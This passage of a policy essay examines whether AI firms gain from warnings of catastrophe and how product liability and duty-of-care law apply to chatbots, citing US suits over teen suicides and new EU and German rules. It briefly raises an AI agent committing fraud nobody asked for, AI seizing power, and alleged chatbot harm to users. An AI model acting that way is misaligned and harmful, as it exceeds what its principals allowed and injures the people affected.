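This was deference, but it is hard to credit the warnings for it. Trump's government had been removing AI rules since January 2025, when it was openly impatient with talk of safety. The chief executives of two signatories, Meta and Nvidia, had long dismissed such fears. Amodei, whom Basu describes as a bogeyman for Trump's supporters, told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as an accomplishment. The companies may lose even this light treatment, because the White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

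Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. He said its purpose was American leadership in a technology bigger than the Industrial Revolution. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, which suggests that the government now sees AI as a security matter. But the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, also leads it (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). The force will consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Trump gave no details of its powers or of any oversight role (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026), so it could either protect the companies or supervise them.

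Government support for data centres has a similar explanation. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for them as part of a plan to win an AI race, and he backed more of them on the day of the accord, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*. Virginia has exempted data-centre equipment from sales tax since about 2010 to attract investment. But after OpenAI's finance chief suggested in November 2025 that the government might guarantee loans for the company's computers, she withdrew the remark within hours, and Sacks said there would be no federal bailout for AI.

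Warnings can still support the security argument. Semafor reported that Amodei, in a January 2026 essay, said AI might seize power or help autocratic states repress people, and urged democracies to outpace autocracies and restrict chip exports to China. Those restrictions would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. But Nvidia, which sells the chips, has lobbied against the restrictions, so the industry as a whole doesn't gain.

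Security work directly reduces liability in one part of American law. The Supreme Court decided in 1988 that a manufacturer isn't liable for a design defect in military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer disclosed the dangers it knew about. This rule could protect an AI company that builds a system for the army, but not one whose chatbot injures a teenager at home.

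### The excuses companies use

If companies benefited from fear of catastrophe in the way Osborne says, we would expect them to mention catastrophe when they argue against regulation. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on this in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They strongly criticize the industry and consider its influence over governments an emergency.

The researchers looked for signs of capture, in which an industry bends regulation or public debate to its own interests. They listed 27 methods of capture, from bribery to funding research, and looked for them in 100 news articles. Experts had collected 25 of the articles for their relevance. The other 75 were Reuters stories published around the time of three international AI summits, sampled from more than 24,000 search results. Two people read each article separately, then resolved their disagreements. The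 researchers found 249 instances.

In 49 of the articles, the researchers also found a story that somebody used to justify capture, and they sorted these stories into 11 types. The most common, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16% of all the articles, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15%. Appeals to the national interest, including warnings about falling behind or losing the AI race, came third, and competitiveness came fourth, with 12%. None of the 11 types was the danger of catastrophe, although one of the three summits, the British meeting at Bletchley Park, was mainly about catastrophic risk.

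This supports the national security part of Osborne's claim, but not the part about the apocalypse. Companies do appeal to national security, and they usually name China as the threat.

Another team might get rather different totals, because each article's two readers initially agreed on every method in only 21 cases and on none in 35. One of the 27 methods, "ethics washing", includes posing as a guardian of safety without doing anything meaningful, which is close to what Osborne describes. Even a warning that appears in no argument against a rule might help a company by making its executives seem like natural advisers to ministers. Birhane and colleagues say they can't show what effect any of this had on regulation.

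OpenAI has made the security argument in writing. In August 2024 it told a California state senator that regulation of the most advanced models should be left to the federal government because AI matters to national security. In March 2025 it advised the White House that companies which voluntarily cooperated with federal testing should be protected from liability, including from some state laws. It also wrote that the AI race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could use any data they liked while American ones lost the right to train on copyrighted work. This is very close to what Osborne alleges, because OpenAI was using national security to seek relief from both liability and copyright. But the danger it described was a Chinese victory, and it could have made the same case without anyone worrying about extinction.

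### Who warns and who resists

Writing in The Obsolete Newsletter in late 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely reviewed technology executives' public statements about AI. He reasoned that if fear of extinction served the industry, its richest leaders would be spreading it, but he found that most of them played it down. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon thought it overhyped. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who has probably gained more from AI than anyone, compared the technology to a microwave oven. Elon Musk was the only current head of a very large technology company who had explicitly said that AI might end humanity.

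Companies' positions on SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, and on the EU's 2025 code of practice show a similar pattern. The code is voluntary and has chapters on transparency, copyright and safety.

| Company | What its leaders say about extinction | SB 1047 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Warn often | Qualified support after amendments | Signed |
| xAI | Musk warns often | Musk backed it | Signed only the safety chapter |
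| OpenAI | Altman warned early, and less since | Opposed | Signed |
| Google | Hassabis signed the 2023 statement; others say little | Opposed | Signed |
| Meta | Dismissive | Opposed | Refused |

The companies that had warned most about catastrophe also put up the least resistance to these rules. Five companies are too few to prove much, but Mistral, a French developer, is another example. It was among the most determined opponents of the AI Act's rules for large models, and Birhane and colleagues note that a former French minister for digital affairs had become its adviser and shareholder. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has compared Silicon Valley's belief in human-level AI to religion, as Osborne does, and such scepticism about superintelligence can be as useful to a company as fear of it.

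Anthropic's support was conditional. It asked California to drop most of the state's powers to act before any harm had occurred, and to rely on making companies pay for catastrophes they caused. After legislators changed the bill, the company told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that it was not certain. Critics saw Anthropic's request as an attempt to weaken the bill. The changes did weaken it, but they also moved it towards liability, which Osborne recommends.

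The following year Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. OpenAI did not endorse it and suggested California should accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead. The law's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so it does little to keep small competitors out. It does give companies some of the secrecy Osborne complains of, because they can redact published documents to protect national security.

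The table leaves out the harms that matter most to Osborne. A company can support a law about catastrophes, which may never affect it, while fighting rules that would cost it money now. xAI signed the EU's chapter on safety but not the one on copyright. In December 2025 it sued California over a law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Musk's warnings about extinction have not made his company more willing to accept ordinary regulation. The company doesn't seem to have gained an exemption from them either, since it had to go to court to seek one.

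OpenAI's position on liability in Illinois is harder to defend. Wired reported in April 2026 that the company supported a bill to protect AI developers from lawsuits over disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people, or did at least $1 billion of damage. Developers would have to publish safety reports, and would lose the protection if they had acted intentionally or recklessly. This is the best evidence for Osborne's claim, because a company that had said AI might end the world was asking not to be liable for a much smaller disaster. But Anthropic, the other company whose warnings he would presumably object to most, opposed the bill.

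### Money in the 2026 midterms

The industry's largest campaign fund, Leading the Future, was on the side of people who dismiss the warnings. It is a super PAC, an American political fund that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Its main backers are the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It said it raised $125 million in 2025. By February 2026, Meta had put $65 million into campaign funds of its own. That month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want more AI regulation.

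Leading the Future argued that a patchwork of state laws would stifle innovation and help China overtake the United States. An early target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a law on catastrophic risks and was running for Congress. The fund's advertisements had little to do with AI and attacked his former job at Palantir, which had worked for the immigration authorities. Fear of extinction did not help the fund, because it was trying to defeat a politician who wanted to act on that fear.

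Marc Andreessen, one of the investment firm's founders, had made an accusation much like Osborne's, though he had a commercial interest in his version. In 2023 he wrote that some of the people warning about AI were like bootleggers under Prohibition, who profited from a ban that others supported on principle. He expected the warnings to bring rules that protected the big companies from competition. Sacks accused Anthropic of the same strategy in October 2025. Osborne thinks the warnings bring too little regulation and Andreessen thinks they bring too much, so the two men can't both be right about how the companies benefit.

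According to figures available in early 2026, the funds opposed to strict regulation had about nine times as much money as Anthropic had given to the other side. If warnings reliably brought deference, the companies and investors behind those funds would not have needed to put about $190 million into them.

### Warnings that cost something

Many people who warn of extinction have no AI product to sell. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely. David Krueger, a former Cambridge professor who helped set up Britain's AI Safety Institute, thinks extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course, according to Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*. They have reputations and research careers to protect, but they gain nothing when a government defers to OpenAI. This counts against Ball's suggestion that the industry imposed the story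 on the public, though companies may still benefit from repeating it.

A company's warning is more believable if the company gives something up. The Spectator Australia reported that in 2026 Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos model from general release because of the risk it posed to computer security, and that the UK's AI Security Institute confirmed the model was much better at attacking systems than any other it had tested. Anthropic lost sales, though it let selected organisations use the model and gained a great deal of publicity. The linguist Emily Bender told the BBC that such announcements were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", and that companies were drawing attention away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). The word "unsubstantiated"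 is unfair in the case of Mythos, because a government body had tested the model.

Amodei's announcement of a training delay on 30 November was harder to mistake for advertising. Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. According to the passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, no incident had prompted the delay. The company would also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using any model that advances the frontier to help build better ones. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, points out that the news came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, when most companies would avoid worrying new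 shareholders.

The delay will do little to reduce the danger. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, which wants a much longer pause. The project estimates that six weeks without pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait while AI took over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

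These figures measure how much safer the delay makes the world, but they are very little evidence of whether Amodei means what he says. That depends on how much Anthropic gives up by delaying. He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but nobody outside the company has estimated the loss. His essay also explains how Anthropic benefits from caution. He writes that many recruits choose the company because of a responsible practice, and he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down. Customers sometimes respond in the same way. Anthropic therefore probably loses less from the delay than it seems to, though delaying would be a strange way to avoid regulation.

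Amodei also asks for laws that would bind his own company. He wants compulsory testing and inspectors with roughly the same access as employees. He would let the government block the release of a dangerous model, or even its training. He would also require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted. He thinks federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. A company seeking the deference that Osborne describes would not normally ask for any of this. But Amodei's five principles concern the most advanced models and their risks, and would do nothing for authors or data labellers.

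### Intention and benefit

Osborne's phrase about companies "framing themselves" as guardians suggests that they do it on purpose. Even Kayser-Bril doubts there was a plan. He imagines a secret meeting like the one at the Plaza Hotel, but says executives more likely saw the power of the story and pushed ahead.

Companies can also benefit from these warnings without anyone intending it. Someone who believes that AI will transform or destroy the world is more likely to found an AI company, and will make a more exciting pitch to investors, than someone who expects only modest improvements to software. After ten years, the surviving companies will tend to have leaders who sincerely hold beliefs that suit their business.

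Most of what executives say in public fits both explanations. Altman said in 2015 that AI would probably destroy the world, and that people would build some great companies first. By late 2023 he expected "the best world ever". Lovely thinks Altman and others softened their warnings as investors and regulators began to pressure them, the opposite of what one would expect if warnings kept regulators away. A reader replied that Altman might have used the fear to attract money and staff, then dropped it when it became inconvenient.

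Private messages are much better evidence. Lawyers proved what the tobacco companies intended with the companies' own files, including a 1969 memo that said "Doubt is our product". The equivalent for an AI company would be an email proposing to talk about extinction because a bill on copyright or chatbots was coming up for a vote. Nothing like that has appeared, although lawsuits have made some of the industry's early correspondence public. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be better if someone other than Google got there first. This reads like real concern mixed with ambition. At least one executive thought in private that the warnings were bad for business. Lovely also retells an account of a 2014 meeting at which Zuckerberg tried to persuade Musk to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg didn't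 want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do the world harm.

If executives talked more about extinction in the weeks before votes on ordinary consumer protection, and less before votes on catastrophic risk, that would also suggest they meant to deflect attention from present harms. Researchers could check this using speeches and lobbying records, but nobody seems to have done so.

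Whether companies gain is a separate question, and Anthropic's flotation has made it easier to study because investors can now raise or lower the company's value within minutes of a warning. If its shares reliably rose after its own warnings, and rose further when officials responded with praise or a contract, Osborne would have good evidence that the company benefits, whatever Amodei intended. The shares have traded for only a few weeks, which is too short a time to tell.

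The warnings could even increase the companies' liability. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu. Such a disclosure helps protect a company from later shareholder claims that it hid the danger. But the duty of care covers harm that a company could have foreseen, and a developer that has spent years predicting a kind of disaster will struggle to argue in court that it couldn't have foreseen it.

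## Applying product liability and duty of care to AI

Osborne proposes applying existing product liability and duty-of-care law to AI, which would give AI companies a reason to prevent any injury that costs less to prevent than to compensate. Officials wouldn't have to decide in advance how a chatbot should behave, which is an advantage because chatbots change every few months.

American courts had started applying these laws to chatbots before Osborne's essay appeared. In Europe, it was too unclear how the old rules on defective products applied to software, and new rules apply from 9 December 2026. The phrase "existing law" therefore describes his proposal better in the United States than in Germany, where he works.

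### What a claimant has to prove

The duty of care belongs to the law of negligence. A claimant has to prove that the defendant owed her reasonable care, that it didn't take that care, that this failure caused her harm, and that the law compensates harm of that kind. To decide what care is reasonable, American courts often use a formula named after the judge Learned Hand, as JOLT Digest, a Harvard publication on law and technology, explains. A defendant is negligent if:

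B < P × L

B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of the loss. Suppose that passing conversations about suicide to trained staff would cost a chatbot company $20 million a year and prevent four deaths. American government agencies value preventing a death at roughly $13 million, so the precaution is worth about $52 million, more than its cost, and leaving it out is negligent. In a real case, the two sides would mostly argue about how many deaths the precaution would prevent.

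Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product pays even if it took every possible care, but the claimant still has to prove that the product had a defect and that the defect caused the harm. A single cracked bottle has a manufacturing defect, while a design defect is a dangerous feature that every copy of the product shares. Chatbot cases are mostly about design, with some claims about missing warnings.

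American courts have two main tests for a design defect. Under the first, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, courts weigh the design's risks against its benefits, usually by considering whether the maker could reasonably have used a safer design. The second test is close to negligence, though courts judge the product rather than the company's conduct. California, where most of the private suits against OpenAI are, lets claimants use either test. If they use the second and show that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

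Some lawyers who favour negligence think it must be extended to cover AI. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes two changes for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Courts are often reluctant to compensate purely financial or emotional harm in negligence cases, but he would allow such claims when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. He would also borrow the malfunction doctrine from product liability. Under that doctrine, if a new car's brakes fail on an ordinary road, a jury may infer a defect without knowing which part broke. A similar rule for AI would help claimants who can show what a model did but not why, which will probably be most of them.

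### Europe's new rules

The EU has made manufacturers liable without fault since 1985, but lawyers disagreed about whether software on its own was a product. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) settles this by defining software as a product, whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. A free chatbot is covered if a company supplies it in the course of business, but open-source software developed outside any business is exempt.

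A claimant must prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, according to the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive*. The damage can be death or injury, harm to property, or the loss of personal data files. Injury includes medically recognised damage to psychological health, as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* notes, and this matters a good deal for chatbots.

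A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect. Judges have to consider foreseeable misuse, including by children, and a company can't make a defective product safe just by adding warnings. If a company designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour, it remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Its responsibility also continues after the sale as long as it can send updates.

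Each member country has to write the directive into its own law. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reports that the German parliament did so in October, in the first full revision of these rules since 1989. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the German government's bill of February, sets out how a claimant can get at evidence that only the company holds:

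1. The claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. The court orders the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
3. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a binding safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
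4. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the injury if such defects typically cause such injuries.
5. If proof is still excessively difficult, for instance because the technology is so complex, the claimant only has to show that a defect, a causal link or both are probable.

The last step is a bigger change in Germany than it would be in America. A German judge in a civil case normally has to be convinced that a claim is true, while an American jury only has to find it more likely than not.

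DIHK's *Stellungnahme Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a response from Germany's national chambers of commerce, objects that the disclosure rules contradict basic principles of civil procedure and will force companies to produce elaborate documentation. But the federal government estimated that the rules would cost all companies, across every kind of product, a total of about €26,000 a year, which would pay for only a handful of disclosure orders. If that estimate is roughly right, the rules will be little burden to industry and will do less to advance Osborne's aims than the text of the law suggests.

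The old law continues to apply to products released by 8 December 2026. A chatbot released in 2025 and updated since then could fall under either law, because the bill treats a product as new after a substantial modification, such as one that changes its purpose and creates a new danger. Judges will have to decide which updates qualify.

The EU has also given up on a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 for claims based on fault, including suits against businesses that used AI systems carelessly. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Product liability therefore has new rules, but claims for breach of the duty of care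 still depend on 27 national laws, mostly written before AI mattered.

### One death under two legal systems

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI, a companion chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, and Google. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of her claims proceed. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in its design rather than the ideas or expressions in its messages. She also declined, at that stage, to accept that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the US constitution.

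In January 2026, the month Osborne's essay appeared, the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so the case never reached a jury. Conway's ruling is influential, but other judges don't have to follow it.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, killed himself in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August for negligence and for defects in ChatGPT's design and warnings. They say OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that nobody intervened. OpenAI replied in November that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had had suicidal thoughts long before he used it, and that he had broken its terms of use by bypassing its safeguards.

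Under California law, the Raines first have to show that they are suing over a product. American courts have long refused to treat the ideas in a book as a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a strict liability claim by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The Raines will therefore do better to complain about features such as memory, flattery and the lack of an automatic cut-off than about particular sentences. They have a good argument that a safer design was possible, because they say ChatGPT was built to refuse some requests for copyrighted text outright, so it could presumably have ended a conversation about suicide too.

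Causation is harder to prove. The parents have to persuade a jury that the design was a substantial factor in their son's death. Courts have often treated suicide as a person's own act, which breaks the chain between a defendant's conduct and the death, though there are exceptions. Transcripts of what the chatbot wrote can't establish what their son would have done without it.

If the same thing happened in Germany, with a chatbot released after 9 December, the family would not have to argue about whether software is a product. They would still face a form of the mushroom problem, because the directive excludes information, including the content of media files and e-books. In 2021 the EU's highest court held that bad advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product, after the newspaper mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes.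 A chatbot company will surely say that its product supplied only information. The family would reply that the danger came from the program's behaviour over months of conversation. I think they would have the better argument, but no court has decided the question.

The German rules would help them in other ways. OpenAI's terms of use would be a weak defence, because the bill stops a company from contracting out of liability and teenagers predictably ignore such terms. The court could order the company to hand over its safety tests, which American claimants can already obtain through pretrial discovery. The easier standard for causation might also apply, although it is meant mainly for technically complex cases and the hardest question here would be about a teenager's mind.

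Winning would bring the German family much less money. The bill provides for funeral costs, lost financial support and a payment for grief, which German courts usually set at around €10,000 for each close relative. An American jury can award millions, and sometimes punitive damages as well. The German rules make a claim easier to prove but give a large AI company very little financial reason to change its product. They might still lead to changes through publicity or a large number of claims.

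*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 complaints that eight US state attorneys general and several private claimants filed against OpenAI on 13 and 14 October. One of the private suits concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), a campaigning legal organisation that helped to bring it. The group and its partners had already filed a dozen other suits in California, where the state's courts are handling many of them together. Florida sued in June, so courts in nine states are due to consider similar claims in parallel.

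The attorneys general mainly accuse OpenAI of deception, for claiming without justification that its products were safe. A state can generally win such a claim without proving that a chatbot caused any particular death, so this route may prove more practical than product liability. Iowa added a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, and the complaints cite the break-in at Hugging Face. These are the kind of ordinary lawsuits Osborne recommends, but they also address loss of control, which he calls a fantasy.

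Some private cases may be easier to prove than the Raines'. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a suit by the parents of a woman who died after ChatGPT allegedly designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medicine. A doctor can testify far more confidently about the effects of stopping such a drug than about why someone took their own life.

### How common psychological harm is

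Osborne told Business Insider that psychological harm linked to chatbots was among the most overlooked risks. By January 2026 that was only partly true. Seven families and users had sued OpenAI on one day the previous November, California had passed a law on companion chatbots, and the Federal Trade Commission was questioning seven companies about chatbots' effects on children. But researchers still knew very little about how often the harm occurred.

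The largest figures come from OpenAI. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, the numbers are:

800 million × 0.0015 = 1.2 million people a week

800 million × 0.0007 = 560,000 people a week

These are large numbers of people in distress, but the figures don't measure how many of them ChatGPT harmed. About 5% of American adults say they have seriously considered suicide in the past year, and many would talk to whatever was available. Roughly 730,000 people in the world die by suicide each year. ChatGPT's weekly users were about a tenth of the world's population. If they were typical of it, around 73,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect, and some would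 leave long conversations with it. A few dreadful transcripts can therefore prove that a chatbot behaved badly, but we can't use them to work out how many deaths it causes.

A study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab tested for milder effects in 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation but not the amount of use, so lonely people may simply have talked to it more. Psychiatrists in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients and found a few dozen whose chatbot use appeared to have harmed them, most often by worsening delusions. The true number is probably higher because clinicians don't routinely ask about chatbots, but the records can't prove that chatbots caused the harm.

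Chatbots also help some people. In a 2025 trial with 210 adults, a chatbot that researchers had built for therapy reduced symptoms of depression by about half over four weeks, a much larger reduction than in a waiting-list group. General-purpose chatbots had not been tested this way, but a court that weighs risks against benefits would have to consider the people who found them useful.

Severe harm probably affects a small share of users, but the total harm is still serious because so many people use these products. The companies could estimate the rate more precisely by comparing users before and after a change in a model's behaviour. They hold the data but have little commercial reason to publish the result. Court-ordered disclosure may inform the public more than it helps the individual claimants.

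### Osborne's list in court

Psychological injury fits product liability reasonably well. Most of the other harms that Osborne lists don't.

| Harm | Does product liability cover it? | Law that fits better |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological injury to users | Yes, with proof of defect and causation | Consumer protection law can help too |
| Labelling work | No, because the finished product didn't injure the worker | Employment and workplace safety law |
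| Copying creative work | No | Copyright law |
| Data expropriation | No, and the EU directive leaves out privacy violations | Data protection law |
| Emissions from data centres | No, because they don't come from a defect in the AI | Environmental law |
| Polluted information | Rarely, because few people can show an injury | Mostly none, apart from defamation and consumer law |

The duty of care covers somewhat more. A labeller with a psychiatric injury could argue that the developer should have foreseen it, and neighbours of a badly run gas turbine might have a claim. But a negligence claim requires identifiable damage to an identifiable person, so it can't address a search engine that has become slightly worse for everyone.

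The directive also does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, and it compensates only individuals. As a company, Hugging Face could not use it to claim for the July break-in and would have to rely on contract law, negligence or the law on computer crime. Osborne's proposal addresses one of his complaints well, but dealing with the rest would require several other bodies of law.

### The cost of relying on lawsuits

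A product liability suit can begin only after someone has been injured, and bringing one takes money and stamina. American lawyers often work for a share of the award, typically a third or more, so they will take a case over a teenager's death but not one over a few months of unhealthy dependence. In Germany the losing side generally pays both sides' costs, which discourages uncertain claims. Settlements like Garcia's bring a family relief and spare it a trial, but they set no precedent for later cases.

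Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has a more general objection. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he argues that innovative American technologies very often have limited exposure to tort law, the law of civil wrongs, including negligence and product liability. His examples include COVID vaccines, SpaceX launches, mobile phone towers and social media.

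He has some historical support. American factories delivered almost 18,000 small aircraft in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. Manufacturers blamed lawsuits, many over planes that were decades old, although a recession and expensive fuel also hurt the industry. Congress then barred most suits over parts more than 18 years old, and production partly recovered.

But the industries in Dean Ball's examples didn't all get legal protection on the same terms. The government reviews vaccines and licenses rocket launches in advance, and it requires launch companies to carry insurance. Those industries gave up some freedom in return for protection from lawsuits. Social media companies, by contrast, got immunity for their users' posts with almost no conditions, and states have spent years suing over the results. For AI, Ball has suggested protecting developers from some claims if they meet the standards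 of private certifiers. How well that works would depend almost entirely on who approves the certifiers.

Readers of the first part of his series raised a different problem with the duty of care. One, on Hyperdimensional, worried that AI companies could always justify their precautions as reasonable, because courts lack the expertise to tell whether a safety measure is meaningful. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) offers a partial answer. It recommends that developers comprehensively document how they manage the risks of their most advanced models, and argues, using examples from nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity, that transparency reduces the liability of responsible companies. Judges without technical expertise could use this documentation to question why a company ignored its own findings, as they can when an airline ignores its own inspection report.

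The Center for Humane Technology agrees with Osborne about accountability but not about existing law. In *A Framework for Incentivizing Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development and Use*, it argues that courts will settle the uncertainties too slowly, and it favors a new statute with clear duties and some limits on liability. The complaint about speed seems fair, since after two years of chatbot litigation no court has issued a final ruling on whether a chatbot's words are part of a product.

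### When the damage exceeds what a company can pay

Liability works badly as a deterrent against a catastrophe, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of an accident that kills a million people. At $13 million a life, the damage is $13 trillion:

Expected harm: 0.01 × $13 trillion = $130 billion

Expected cost to the company: 0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion

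A company that thought only of its money would spend about a thirteenth of what safety was worth.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor and senior fellow at the think tank Institute for Law & AI, proposed a way round this in a 2024 paper on tort law and catastrophic AI risk. He would make developers strictly liable for harm from dangerous AI, as American law already does for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, so claimants would not need to find a defect. He would also require developers to carry liability insurance.

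His most original idea is to make companies pay for a catastrophe before it happens, by adding punitive damages to smaller accidents that reveal the same danger. Suppose a new system has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, so the expected harm is $100 million. Suppose there is also a 1% chance of a smaller accident from the same weakness, after which somebody is able to sue. For the company to bear the whole expected cost of the disaster, the smaller accident has to carry punitive damages of:

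$100 million ÷ 0.01 = $10 billion

A developer who had to pay that bill would have a strong reason to fix the weakness early, and an insurer would have one to check. The Hugging Face incident, which was a serious warning but did little immediate damage, is the sort of case Osborne has in mind.

Courts would struggle to apply Weil's system. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and that a jury may not use them to punish harm to people outside the case. A legislature would probably have to create the system, and even then the constitutional limits might block it. Judges would also need an estimate of how likely the catastrophe was, which would bring back the argument about probabilities that Osborne wants to leave behind. He would presumably put the likelihood at zero, which would make the extra damages zero as well.

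Weil is also less confident than Osborne about existing law. In The Washington Post's *Who takes responsibility for AI?*, he said that judges will want to hold companies liable when a chatbot does something that would be illegal for a human, but that current rules may not cover more independent systems. In his example, an owner tells an AI agent to increase her company's profits, and it commits a fraud that nobody asked for. The owner could say she never intended the fraud, and the developer could say the agent was following its customer's instructions. California has limited such defenses since January 2026 by barring companies that develop or use an AI system there from arguing that the system acted autonomously.

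The Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 pause letter, now asks for much the same remedy as Osborne, although it takes the risk of extinction seriously and he dismisses it. Writing for the institute in *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product*, Tsalidis (2026) argues that the rules for cars, medicines and power tools should apply to the most powerful AI systems, and complains that developers say state product liability laws don't apply to them. This weakens Osborne's claim that talk of the apocalypse lets companies avoid responsibility, since some of the people who talk about it most are trying to hold companies liable.

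### Preemption and the AI Act

Most American product liability law is state law, so federal preemption could end many of these cases. The Senate rejected a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in July 2025. In an executive order that December, President Trump told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked for a draft federal law that would override many of them, with an exception for child safety. An executive order can't abolish a state's tort law by itself, and plaintiffs were still filing state-law claims against OpenAI in October 2026.

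The wording of any federal law would matter a great deal. In 2008 the Supreme Court decided that patients could not sue under state law over the design of medical devices that had passed the government's strictest review, because Congress had barred states from adding safety "requirements" and the court counted a successful lawsuit as one. A ban on state AI requirements could remove product liability claims in the same way unless Congress expressly kept them, and few voters would notice the omission. A bill that senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025 would instead class AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over them, while letting states add further protections.

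Europe has kept its liability reform on schedule but delayed part of the AI Act. The act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that help employers choose staff, were due to apply in August 2026. The delay the Commission proposed in November 2025 moves them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. This can make it harder for claimants to prove a defect, because a court may presume one when a product breaches a binding safety rule, and claimants can't rely on a rule that doesn't apply yet.

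A family suing over a general-purpose chatbot would lose less, since such a chatbot is not normally a high-risk system under the act. They may be able to rely on the act's ban, in force since February 2025, on AI that exploits people's age or disability to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The first German judge to hear such a case would have to decide whether that ban counts as a product safety rule and whether a chatbot that flatters a lonely teenager breaks it.
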